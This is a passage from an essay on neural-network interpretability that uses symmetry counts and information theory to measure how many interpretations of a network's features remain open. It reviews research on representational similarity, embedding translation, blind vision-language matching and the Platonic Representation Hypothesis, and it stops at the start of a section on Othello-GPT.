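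On the account based on deployment functions, a model with no fine-tuning can represent the city of Paris, provided that people use it to answer questions about the world and the feature helps it do so. On Williams's account, that model's success still depends only on predicting text. Supporters of the two accounts can agree about every activation and the effects of every intervention and still disagree about what entry 4,071 represents, because the accounts take the standard of success from different sources.

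## How much information each account leaves to be supplied

The philosophical accounts disagree about which facts fix a feature's content, but we can compare them by counting the interpretations each leaves open. If $N$ interpretations of a network's features remain after we learn something about it, we are still missing about $\log_2 N$ *bits*. This is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one interpretation, since each answer can at best halve the number remaining. Eight open interpretations mean three missing bits, and one means none.

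The calculations below for hues, modular addition and traffic are illustrations, not published measurements. They treat all open interpretations as equally likely and assume exact, noiseless structure, which real networks at best approximate. They show what each kind of information could contribute under ideal conditions.

### Matchings and symmetries

Suppose the features have exactly the same structure as an external domain that we have already named, so at least one isomorphism $f$ pairs the features with the things in the domain. We want to know how many other pairings also preserve the structure.

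A *symmetry* is a way of rearranging the features among themselves that leaves every relation unchanged. If $\sigma$ is a symmetry, then rearranging the features by $\sigma$ and applying $f$ afterwards gives another structure-preserving matching. Conversely, take any structure-preserving matching $g$. If we follow $g$ from a feature to a thing and then follow $f$ backwards to a feature, we have rearranged the features without disturbing any relation, so $f^{-1}\circ g$ is a symmetry. Each symmetry therefore gives exactly one matching, and each matching comes from exactly one symmetry:

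$$\text{matchings left} = |\mathrm{Aut}(V)|, \qquad \text{bits missing} = \log_2 |\mathrm{Aut}(V)|.$$

Here $\mathrm{Aut}(V)$ is the set of symmetries of the features, including the trivial one, which leaves every feature in place. If that is the only symmetry, the structure determines what every feature is matched with, and no further information is needed.

An *anchor* is a feature whose content we already know. Knowing it rules out every matching that gives the feature a different content. If the symmetries can move the anchor to $m$ positions, including its own, it supplies $\log_2 m$ bits, so some anchors supply much more information than others.

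### Twelve hues

Suppose twelve features form a circle, and the only relation among them is "next to". The domain is twelve evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel: red, orange, yellow, chartreuse, green, spring green, cyan, azure, blue, violet, magenta and rose.

If we ignore the circle, there are $12! = 479{,}001{,}600$ ways to match the features with the hues, so 28.8 bits must still be supplied. If we use the circle, we can match one feature with any of the twelve hues and its neighbour with either of the two adjacent hues, which determines the rest. This leaves 24 possible matchings, or 4.6 bits.

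Suppose we learn which feature represents red. We still don't know which direction the hues run around the circle, so two matchings remain and one bit is missing. Learning which feature represents any other hue would tell us the direction, except for cyan, which is opposite red and so is in the same place in both matchings.

| What we know | Matchings left | Bits missing |
|---|---|---|
| Only that there are twelve features and twelve hues | 479,001,600 | 28.8 |
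| Both sets form a circle | 24 | 4.6 |
| The circle and one anchor | 2 | 1 |
| The circle and two opposite anchors | 2 | 1 |
| The circle and two anchors that are not opposite | 1 | 0 |

A full lexicon requires much more information. If we choose each label separately from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each takes $\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6$ bits, and the twelve together take about 187 bits.

These figures depend on what counts as a match. The definition of a structural correspondence given earlier requires the mapping to preserve the relation in one direction only, and allows several features to share a hue. 11,112 mappings meet that definition, including one that sends the features alternately to red and orange. A resemblance account that requires no more than this leaves 13.4 bits missing instead of 4.6.

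Even spacing also makes the circle unusually symmetrical. Suppose we measure distances as well, and one gap is one per cent wider than the other eleven, both among the features and among the hues. Exact measurement would leave only two matchings, mirror images of each other. With a little noise, though, the other 22 matchings would fit almost as well.

### The cost of naming the domain and the relation

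The figure of 4.6 bits applies only if we already know that the features represent hues. The months of the year, the hours on a clock face and the notes of the chromatic scale also form circles of twelve, and we can't tell from the features' arrangement which of these domains they represent. Choosing the domain from a list of $M$ possible domains, each with its relation, takes another $\log_2 M$ bits. A list of a million would add about 20 bits, for a total of about 25. That is still far below 187, and we need to specify the domain only once, however many features it covers.

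Knowing that the features form a circle saves information only if the list of allowed circular orders is short. The twelve hues have $12!/24 = 19{,}958{,}400$ circular orders, most of which nobody would think of. Newman's objection, in numerical form, is that if we allow all of them, choosing one takes about 24 bits, which is exactly what we saved by knowing that the features form a circle.

The closest published counterpart to this way of counting is Takemura, Inoue and Nishino's *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026). They study systems that combine a neural network with logical rules, and ask how many ways of assigning concepts to the network's outputs satisfy all the rules. In one example, three outputs must stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the one before it, with 0 following 2. The assignments $(0,1,2)$, $(1,2,0)$ and $(2,0,1)$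 all satisfy this, and fixing any one output at its intended value removes the two unintended assignments.

They also prove a lower bound on the number of anchors. If there are $r$ possible labels, learning one label supplies at most $\log_2 r$ bits, so choosing among $N$ assignments takes at least $\log_r N$ labels, rounded up. For the hues, $\log_{12} 24 \approx 1.3$, so we need at least two anchors, and two are enough if we choose them well.

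When a structure has unconnected parts, identifying one part can leave another ambiguous. For example, suppose four outputs stand for the digits 0 to 3 in some order, and the only rules are that the first and fourth add up to 3 and that the second and third do too. Eight of the 24 possible assignments satisfy both rules. Learning the first digit also gives us the fourth, but we can still swap the other two, so that pair needs its own anchor. A feature dictionary with many unconnected clusters could likewise need an anchor for each cluster whose own structure is symmetrical.

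The rules in such a system may describe the domain only partly, and then several assignments can remain even when there are no symmetries. It can also be hard to find out how many remain. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether the rules leave a single assignment is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A structure might therefore determine the content of every feature even if we have no practical way to work it out.

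### Addition modulo 113

The best-known network with exactly describable features is a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so $100 + 20$ gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the training data it was almost always right on the rest.

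They found that the network encodes each number $a$ as a set of waves,

$$\cos\frac{2\pi k a}{113} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{113},$$

mainly for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each value of $k$ places the 113 numbers around a circle. For $k = 14$, adding 1 moves a number $14/113$ of a full turn, or about 45 degrees. The network can then add two numbers by adding their angles, using identities such as

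$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

with $w = 2\pi k/113$. The last step gives each possible answer $c$ a score made up of terms $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which are largest when $c$ is correct.

One circle wouldn't separate the answers well. Eight steps on the circle for $k=14$ make almost one full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 there, compared with 1 for the correct answer. On the circle for $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores $-0.990$. Adding the scores from several circles makes the correct answer stand out.

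The evidence that the network uses these waves is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from those scores, the loss, a measure of the network's error, rose substantially. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

To apply the symmetry rule, we can treat the pattern that the network assigns to each number as one feature, which gives 113 features. Suppose we have these patterns without their names, along with a complete addition table that gives, for any two patterns, the pattern for the sum of their numbers. Without the table, there would be $113!$ ways to assign the numbers to the patterns, and about 612 bits would be missing.

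The table removes almost all of this uncertainty. Some remains because the table stays true if we double every number. For example, $100 + 20 = 7$ modulo 113 becomes $87 + 40 = 14$, which is also true. Multiplying by any number from 1 to 112 also works, and because 113 is prime, no two numbers end up with the same name. There are no other symmetries, because once we decide what to call the pattern for 1, the table fixes the names for $1+1$, $1+1+1$ and so on. The addition table therefore leaves 112 symmetries, or 6.8 bits of uncertainty.

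An anchor at zero supplies no information, because the table already identifies zero as the number that changes nothing when added. Any other anchor supplies all 6.8 bits. If we know which pattern represents 8, for example, we can add it to itself repeatedly to find 16, 24 and eventually all the other numbers.

We cannot recover the numbers from the waves without an anchor, because the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 depend on how the numbers are labelled. If we rename 8 as 1, 16 as 2, and so on, the wave that went round 14 times now goes round once. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) use this kind of renumbering to compare neurons with different frequencies, and find that neurons from three differently built networks look much the same afterwards.

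The renumberings turn the five frequencies into 56 different sets. Identifying the right set takes 5.8 bits and leaves two matchings, each the mirror image of the other. Choosing between them takes one more bit, so the total is again 6.8 bits.

We also have no independent reason to expect one set of frequencies rather than another. Nanda and colleagues repeated the training four times with the same set-up and found three or four main frequencies in each run, but a different selection each time. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such waves emerge in two-layer networks by a "lottery ticket" mechanism. Roughly, the random starting weights already favour some of the patterns that training later strengthens.

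Nanda and colleagues knew from the start which number each input stood for, so they had a reference point for every feature and didn't need to solve this puzzle.

### What a causal record rules out

Causal information lets us rule out possible contents for entry 4,071. Each candidate predicts which texts should activate the entry, so when we test a text, we can cross out every candidate that predicted the wrong response. Narrowing a list of 50,000 words to one takes at least 16 yes-or-no tests, and probably many more, because a typical text is unrelated to Paris and to most of the other candidates, so testing it rules out few of them. Our tests can't separate two candidates that agree on every text we have tried, and if the two agree on every possible text, no further test will separate them.

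Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give an example in which the tests are driving decisions. A network classifies whether a road scene contains a pedestrian and whether it contains a red light, and a fixed rule stops the car if either answer is yes. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops when it should.

There are four situations (only a pedestrian, only a red light, both, or neither) and four possible reports, so there are $4^4 = 256$ ways to assign a report to each situation, which is 8 bits. Correct stopping requires the empty road to produce the empty report, but each of the other three situations can produce any of the three non-empty reports. The decisions therefore leave $3^3 = 27$ possibilities open, or 4.8 bits.

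In their second task, the car is in an emergency and may drive on if there are no pedestrians, so mistaking pedestrians for red lights now leads to a wrong decision. If we assume that the car must still stop for pedestrians and that the network reports in the same way in both tasks, correct decisions in both leave only four possibilities, or 2 bits. In all four, the network reports pedestrians correctly. They differ only in what it reports about the light when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither decision. We could therefore never recover the last 2 bits by watching the car perform these two tasks, but two labeled pictures would be enough if we had access to the reports themselves.

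*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives a general method for counting the possibilities that remain in systems like this. It finds that the number falls when researchers supply labels for the concepts, train the network on several tasks at once, require it to reconstruct its input, or build it to process different concepts separately.

The disjunction problem is different because we already know how the feature responds. If entry 4,071 activates on texts about Paris and on texts about Lyon, and some activations may be mistakes, the entry could represent Paris, Lyon, or either. With $k$ kinds of activating text there are $2^k - 1$ options, so roughly $k$ bits are missing, one for whether activation on each kind is a mistake. Running the same tests again won't supply them, because every option is consistent with the same activations.

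On the functional account, the training history could supply these bits by showing which responses help to explain why training kept the feature. It still could not distinguish between properties that always occurred together in training, as *fly* and *food* did for the frog. The problem is worse when we interpret the network as a whole. If we may redefine the properties to compensate, as in the swap of Paris and Lyon, then any rearrangement of $n$ names keeps every statement true, and $\log_2 n!$ bits are missing. We would be missing the same number if we had no structure at all, which is why the interpretation depends so heavily on Lewis's ranking of natural properties.

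### Two published measures of description length

Interpretability researchers have also measured explanations in bits, but they do so to choose between explanations. They follow the principle of *minimum description length* and prefer the explanation that takes the fewest bits to transmit.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the principle to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend in two parts: the SAE's encodings of the activations, and the decoder that turns those encodings back into approximate activations. We send the decoder only once, so with enough data the encodings account for nearly all the bits. For each token, we have to say which dictionary entries are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ entries are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the encoding of one token needs at most about

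$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. Fewer active entries shorten the message, but usually require a larger dictionary to reach the same accuracy, which makes each entry more expensive to specify.

Ayonrinde and colleagues' main example is an SAE for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The SAE has 25,000 entries, of which about 65 are active at a time. With 7 bits for each active entry's strength, it needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, although this comparison favors the SAE because its reconstruction loses some of the information. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. The paper reports that this dictionary needs 13,993 bits, but its formula yields about 2,006. The SAE's message is the shortest of the three with either figure.

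They also trained SAEs of different sizes on images of handwritten digits, keeping the reconstruction error the same. The SAE with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Larger SAEs had features that looked like whole digits, and smaller ones had features that looked like fragments. This suggests that choosing the SAE with the shortest description can favour features that people find meaningful, at least for simple images.

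But the measure doesn't include what the features mean. Ayonrinde and colleagues say that stating this in natural language would require a further step of interpretation. For example, the message "entry 4,071 is active at strength 2" takes the same number of bits whether the entry represents Paris, Lyon or nothing.

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add a term for that further step. They describe a model $M$ as a set of parts connected by a wiring diagram $W$. An interpretation method $J$ then assigns a human-readable explanation to what each part does. In slightly simplified notation, their *compositional description length* is

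$$L(M, J) = \underbrace{L(W) + \sum_{p} L(p)}_{\text{representation}} + \underbrace{L(J)}_{\text{interpretation}},$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the function that part $p$ computes. The representation cost depends only on the model and the chosen code. The interpretation cost depends on the interpreter, since a part that computes something familiar is easier to explain than one that doesn't correspond to any human concept.

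They prove that this total is an upper bound on the shortest description of the finished explanation $E$:

$$L(E) \le L(M, J).$$

The argument is that anyone who has the wiring, the parts and the interpretation method can produce the explanation from them, so the explanation needs at most as many bits as these do, and possibly far fewer.

By the same definition, breaking a model into simpler parts is worthwhile if it saves at least as much in representation as it adds in interpretation. Gauderis and colleagues illustrate this with a small classifier for animals and colours. Describing it as a single block takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into connected parts reduces this to 1,824, and cutting an unnecessary link between the animal and colour parts reduces it to 1,744.

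All three figures count only the bits needed for the representation. The paper argues that separating animals from colours doesn't make the parts harder to interpret, but it doesn't measure how much information interpreting them takes. This could matter because the last step saves only 80 bits, about enough to specify five one-word labels from a vocabulary of 50,000. A modest increase in the information the interpreter needs would cancel the saving.

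The bits missing according to the symmetry count belong in the interpretation term, $L(J)$, where choosing one of the 24 matchings of features to hues would add 4.6 bits. But we can't use description length to identify the correct matching, because all 24 take the same number of bits. Gauderis and colleagues also require an explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each part computes, within some tolerance, but this doesn't settle the choice either. If we replaced every hue in the lexicon with its opposite, anyone using the altered lexicon consistently could still reconstruct every part, and the explanation would be the same length.

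## Evidence from comparing the geometry of activations

The counts for hues and numbers were based on the assumption that a network's features match some external domain exactly. In trained networks the match is only partial, so researchers have to measure how close it is and how close it would be by chance. They often do this by comparing two tables of distances.

### Representational similarity analysis

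Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, trace the idea to a 1970 paper by the psychologists Shepard and Chipman, who argued that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but has to be more like the representation of a rectangle than like that of a flash of green light. They called this match between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations a *second-order isomorphism*. In 2008 neuroscientists based a statistical method on it, called *representational similarity analysis* (RSA).

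Suppose we run a language model on four sentences, each about a different capital, and record one activation per sentence. We tabulate the distance between each pair of activations, measured for example as one minus their cosine similarity. We then make a second table of the distances between the cities in kilometres. The activation distances below are invented.

| Pair | Kilometres | Rank | Activation distance | Rank |
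|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris–Brussels | 260 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Paris–Madrid | 1,050 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Brussels–Warsaw | 1,160 | 3 | 0.35 | 4 |
| Brussels–Madrid | 1,320 | 4 | 0.32 | 3 |
| Paris–Warsaw | 1,370 | 5 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Madrid–Warsaw | 2,290 | 6 | 0.60 | 6 |

The units differ, so we compare only the order of the entries. If there are $m$ pairs and the two ranks of pair $i$ differ by $d_i$, Spearman's rank correlation is

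$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.94.$$

It is 1 when the two orders agree completely and $-1$ when one reverses the other.

To judge whether a correlation of 0.94 is high, we recompute it for all 24 ways of assigning the city names to the activations. The correct assignment gives the highest correlation, and the next highest is 0.71, which we get by swapping Paris and Brussels. A random assignment therefore has a 1 in 24 chance, or about 4 per cent, of doing as well as the correct one.

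We had to know which activation belonged to which city before we could fill in the table. RSA can therefore test a complete lexicon supplied in advance, but it can't find one. It is also unaffected by the orientation of the activation space, because rotating or reflecting all the activations leaves the distances between them unchanged.

### Colours, places and dates

Abdou and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), asked whether models trained only on text arrange colour words the way people see colours. As Williams describes the study, they prompted three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) with terms such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" and recorded the activations. They compared these with the colours' coordinates in CIELAB, a three-coordinate system in which distances approximate how different two colours look. Using RSA and a linear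 map from one space to the other, they found a modest but statistically significant match. They thought a complete isomorphism unlikely because colour words do more than name colours, and many things besides perception affect how people use them.

Gurnee and Tegmark relied on probes in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran existing models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families on text that named places and events, and fitted linear probes that predict a coordinate, such as a latitude or a date, from the activation $h$:

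$$\hat y = w^\top h + b.$$

The probes recovered locations and dates from some layers. Along certain directions, the activation for an event lay between those for earlier and later events.

A probe can succeed where RSA would fail because it needs only one direction for each coordinate, and the activations may differ in any way along the thousands of other directions. This makes it easier to find a map, whether or not the activations contain one. Cowley and colleagues cite evidence that mappings fitted in high-dimensional spaces can find structure that isn't there, so it matters whether a probe also works on places left out of the fitting. When it does, it has located those places relative to the ones it was fitted on, which served as anchors.

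A good match doesn't show how the structure got into the model. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* cites a 2012 paper by Louwerse and Benesh, which reports that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. Although Middle-earth is fictional, the text can convey its geography because Tolkien kept it consistent. A model could learn the map of Europe from text in the same way. The match could then be the by-product that worries Williams, since the activations may match the statistics of place names, which in turn match the places.

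### Water and temperature

Families of related values, such as temperatures, dates or hues, are often represented along a curve in activation space. Cowley and colleagues note that researchers have found these curves bending through more dimensions than seem necessary. They suggest that each family has to stay comparable with several others, and that no flat arrangement meets all these requirements at once.

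To test part of this idea, they compared words for states of water with temperatures in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each concept, they took the average activation on texts that express it, subtracted the average on texts that don't, and scaled the result to length one. This direction is called a *steering vector* because adding it to the running total while the model writes pushes the output towards the concept. They made 18 steering vectors for water words, such as "frost", "puddle" and "boiling water", and one for each degree from −20 to 110 °C.

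They then applied RSA to the steps between concepts. For example, the step from icy water to boiling water corresponds to the step from 1 to 100 °C. They measured the similarity between every pair of 49 steps among the water words, did the same for the corresponding temperature steps, and correlated the two sets of similarities. In layer 10, the rank correlation was 0.62. With shuffled labels, the correlation averaged 0.31, because two steps that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever their labels, and exceeded 0.41 in only 5 per cent of shuffles.

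The corresponding steps were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.07, so water words and temperatures don't share a "warmer" direction. SAEs didn't reveal a link either, since "boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their top twenty entries. Someone reading an SAE dictionary one entry at a time would probably miss the connection between the two domains, because it lies in how each domain is arranged.

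Cowley and colleagues chose the pairing themselves because trying all the alternatives would have taken too much computation. They also report matching arrangements for argument and war, ideas and food, and importance and size, the pairs behind metaphors such as attacking a claim or digesting a thought. These matches make it harder to determine content from geometry, because if a model arranges its features for arguing and fighting in the same way, an unlabeled cluster with that arrangement could belong to either domain.

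### Starting from 25 words

Word translation was an early test of how far geometry can replace known pairs. The word vectors of two languages form clouds of roughly similar shape, so someone who knows a few translations can try to rotate one cloud onto the other and read off the rest. In 2017 Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre showed that a seed dictionary of 25 word pairs could be enough. In a space of 300 dimensions, 25 pairs determine where the rotation sends at most 25 independent directions, which leaves at least 275 undetermined. To make up for this, the method fitted a rotation to the seed pairs, used it to roughly translate the whole vocabulary, took the closest matches as a larger dictionary, and repeated the process with that dictionary.

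Other methods soon did without the seed, but Dar (2025) points out in *mini-vec2vec* that they could still use outside information about vocabularies, such as which words two languages share and how common each word is. Early methods of this kind also often failed on distantly related languages, such as English and Finnish.

Patel and Pavlick tried something similar in 2022 with examples in a prompt. They gave language models a few text drawings of a small grid world, labeled with words such as "left", and asked for the right word in new grids, including words that weren't in the examples. The largest model, GPT-3, could often supply those words. It could still do this when they rotated the whole world, which changes what each word refers to but preserves the relations among the words. It did much worse when they assigned words to directions at random. So a few anchors helped as long as the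 relations among the words were intact. This is only indirect evidence about geometry because Patel and Pavlick measured the model's answers, not its activations.

### Translating between text models without any pairs

Text-embedding models turn a passage into one vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two such models usually give the same passage unrelated vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator, *vec2vec*, that converts one model's vectors into another's. They trained it on two sets of a million short passages, one embedded by each model, with no passage in both sets.

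The translator learns to meet several requirements at once. Its output should be hard to distinguish from the target model's real vectors, as judged by a second network trained to tell them apart. Translating a vector into the target model's space and back should return roughly the original. Translation should also preserve the similarities among passages. For one pair of models, removing either of the last two requirements reduced accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

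Jha and colleagues tested the translator, vec2vec, on 8,192 new passages at a time. A translation counted as correct if the closest of the target model's 8,192 vectors belonged to the same passage, which would almost never happen by guessing. Between models built on different base networks, vec2vec was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Leaving the vectors unchanged was right about zero per cent of the time, and so was a standard matching algorithm, even though it was given the candidate vectors in advance. The results for three of the models, all built on BERT, are much less informative because their vectors were so alike that leaving them unchanged was already right at least 99 per cent of the time.

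The method worked less well on text less like its training data, which came from search queries and Wikipedia. On medical records, accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Accuracy in translating to and from CLIP, a model trained on images as well as text, ranged from 0 to 72 per cent. The translator also needed many examples. With only 10,000 vectors from one of the two models, accuracy was 1 per cent, compared with 81 per cent with 50,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs.

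Dar reached similar or better accuracy, 96 to 100 per cent, with little more than a rotation. The procedure takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, and each step has a geometric meaning. Dar groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and computes a table of similarities between the cluster centres, $S^A$ for one model and $S^B$ for the other. The next step looks for the pairing $\pi$ of clusters under which the two tables agree best:

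$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}.$$

The paired clusters then serve as anchors. Dar describes every passage by its similarities to the 20 cluster centres and matches passages across the models by comparing these descriptions. Dar then fits a rotation to these rough matches, uses it to find better matches, and repeats the process to improve the rotation further. To make the anchors more reliable, Dar clusters and matches 30 times and combines the results.

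There are $20!$ ways to pair 20 clusters, so choosing one takes about 61 bits. Here the similarities supply nearly all of those bits, presumably because clusters of real text are arranged much less regularly than evenly spaced hues and so have few symmetries. But the experimenters had already chosen the domain. Both methods assume that the two models embedded the same general kind of text, and the two sets of passages used in training came from the same collection.

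vec2vec also shows how labels can move from one model to another. Jha and colleagues translated vectors for tweets from one model, treated as unknown, into the space of a second model they could query. They then embedded the names of 19 topics with the second model and checked which name was closest to each translated tweet. The closest topic was correct for 24 to 38 per cent of tweets. That sounds poor, but embedding tweets and topics with the same model did no better, at 24 to 34 per cent.

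The medical records had 2,673 possible disease labels, and a prediction counted as correct if a true label was among the ten closest. Predictions from vectors translated between different base networks were correct 9 to 36 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 100 per cent when one model embedded both records and labels. The translation evidently keeps the broad topic of a text better than its specialised details.

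### Matching images to words blind

Matching a vision model with a language model is harder because the two receive completely different inputs. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs of each class, such as cats or aeroplanes, and a language model's vectors over several prompts about the class. They then searched for the pairing of image classes with text classes that made the distances in the two spaces most similar.

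With ten classes there are 3,628,800 pairings, few enough to check them all, and a random one gets 10 per cent of the classes right on average. Most of the vision models did better than chance. The best, DINOv2, reached 80 per cent on one set of photographs and 100 per cent on another with the same ten classes. DINOv2 learned from images alone, so it had not already been aligned with text, unlike CLIP, which the study also included.

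A nearly optimal pairing could still be mostly wrong. In one test with ten classes, the best pairing matched every class correctly, while three faster algorithms that find good but not necessarily optimal pairings averaged between 18.5 and 38 per cent correct. This is a practical problem for larger lexicons, because finding the best pairing soon becomes infeasible as they grow. Schnaus and colleagues could prove they had found it for up to 40 classes, but not for 100.

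For the larger tests, Schnaus and colleagues also used the correct pairing to choose sets of classes on which the two models already agreed well. Accuracy was high for small sets and fell as the sets grew. These results show that some groups of concepts can be matched without knowing the correct pairing, but a researcher with an uninterpreted model wouldn't know which groups to choose. Schnaus and colleagues expect such blind matching to fail for abstract concepts such as freedom of speech, which may appear in text but have no counterpart in images. They also list symmetry as a source of ambiguity.

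They also removed the class labels from the images and used an algorithm to sort the images into ten clusters before matching. The best combination of models then classified 51 per cent of the images correctly. The system had no labels showing which images were of cats, but the experimenters already knew what the word "cat" on the language side meant.

Some of the shared geometry may have little to do with learning. Schnaus and colleagues found that agreement between image and text distances falls steadily as one shuffles more of the correct pairs, and they note in a footnote that this also happens with randomly initialised networks. Similar photographs have similar pixels and similar captions share words, so even an untrained network can preserve some of the similarities in its input.

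### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis after correction for chance

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that such matches improve as models do. One of their main pieces of evidence was that measured similarity between vision and language models rises with the language models' capability. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that larger models would score higher on some of these similarity measures even if their representations had nothing in common.

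Part of the reason is width, the number of entries in each activation. Take two models that produce independent random vectors, with $d_x$ and $d_y$ entries of variance one, on the same $n$ inputs. If we add up the squares of all the sample covariances between entries of one and entries of the other, the average total is

$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1},$$

which is not zero and grows with width. Measures that compare the overall pattern of similarities, such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), inherit this problem. Depth adds to it. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 chances to score well by luck.

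*Mutual nearest neighbours* is much less affected by width. For each input, it finds the $k$ closest other inputs in each space and computes the fraction that appear in both lists. With $n$ inputs, the fraction expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width, or about 1 per cent for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the texts to the images, use the same reassignment in every layer, and record the highest score. After many shuffles they take a threshold $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and convert the real score $s$ to

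$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right).$$

A score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 if the threshold is 0.30, and 0.39 if the threshold is 0.01.

They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching texts as in the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable models increasingly agreed about which inputs are close to each other, but Gröger and colleagues found little evidence that they increasingly agree about the distances. They call this weaker form of convergence the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism. It arranges the criteria for alignment in a partial order and finds that the Platonic hypothesis is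 a claim of agreement at the top, while the evidence for it from shared neighbours comes from near the bottom.

Whether models share exact distances or only neighbourhoods affects how many anchors we would need. In the earlier example, knowing only which hues are neighbours left 24 possible matchings, while knowing exact distances with one wider gap left two. If vision and language models share neighbourhoods but not distances, their geometry rules out fewer interpretations than we would expect from the Platonic hypothesis. This is compatible with the success of blind matching on ten classes, because telling cats and dogs from aeroplanes and ships needs only rough agreement. Gröger and colleagues do not dispute that some similarity exists, but they question whether overall similarity grows with capability.

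### Where the first labels come from

Landau and Keren treat this reanalysis as a practical example of the disjunction problem, since larger models offer more opportunities for accidental alignment. This seems to conflate two problems. Shuffling can deal with accidental alignment, but the disjunction problem would remain even if the alignment were perfect and not due to chance. For example, two models might both group some photographs of cows at night with horses. Comparing the models would show that they agree, but not whether they both mistake these cows for horses or both represent a category that includes horses and some cows at night.

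Alignment can still save a lot of work. Suppose another model has a fully labeled feature dictionary, and a rotation maps entry 4,071 very close to the entry labeled "Paris". Our team can adopt that label without an anchor of its own, and could do the same for thousands of other entries. But if the label should have been "Paris or Lyon", the team copies the error. An entry may also have no close match. Even two SAEs trained on the same model can have substantially different dictionaries, and the experiments above mostly aligned vectors for whole passages or classes rather than individual features.

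Someone must also have labeled the other dictionary. If its labels came from a third model by the same method, then the third model needed labels too, so some labels must come from something other than a comparison of geometries. In vec2vec, they come from the model that the researchers can query, by entering an English word and seeing where its vector lies.

A table of distances also doesn't show that later processing responds to them, which is Williams's condition of causal sensitivity. RSA would give a perfect score to a block of numbers arranged like a map of Europe even if nothing else in the network used them. Even Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), who base representation on structural similarity, accept in *Meaning from matching* that RSA alone can't fully characterise the mechanisms involved. Gurnee and colleagues (2025), cited by Cowley and colleagues, did report a mechanism. They found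 attention heads that align two distant curved families of activations before comparing them. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. Establishing this mechanism requires examining what the heads compute as well as how the activations are arranged.

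## Evidence from the inputs that activate a feature

Comparing geometries can't supply the first labels. One possible source is the record of which texts activate a feature and how strongly, which the causal account requires.

Researchers use this record in two ways. To train a probe, they start from a label, such as "noun", and search the activations for a pattern that matches it. To label features automatically, they start from a feature and search for words that fit the texts on which it is active. A probe can find only what researchers thought to look for, and one well-known result changed completely when researchers tried different labels.

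### Black and white, mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, with no description of the board, colours or rules. The trained network's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained one. It did almost as well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had removed from the training data, so it can't simply have memorised games.

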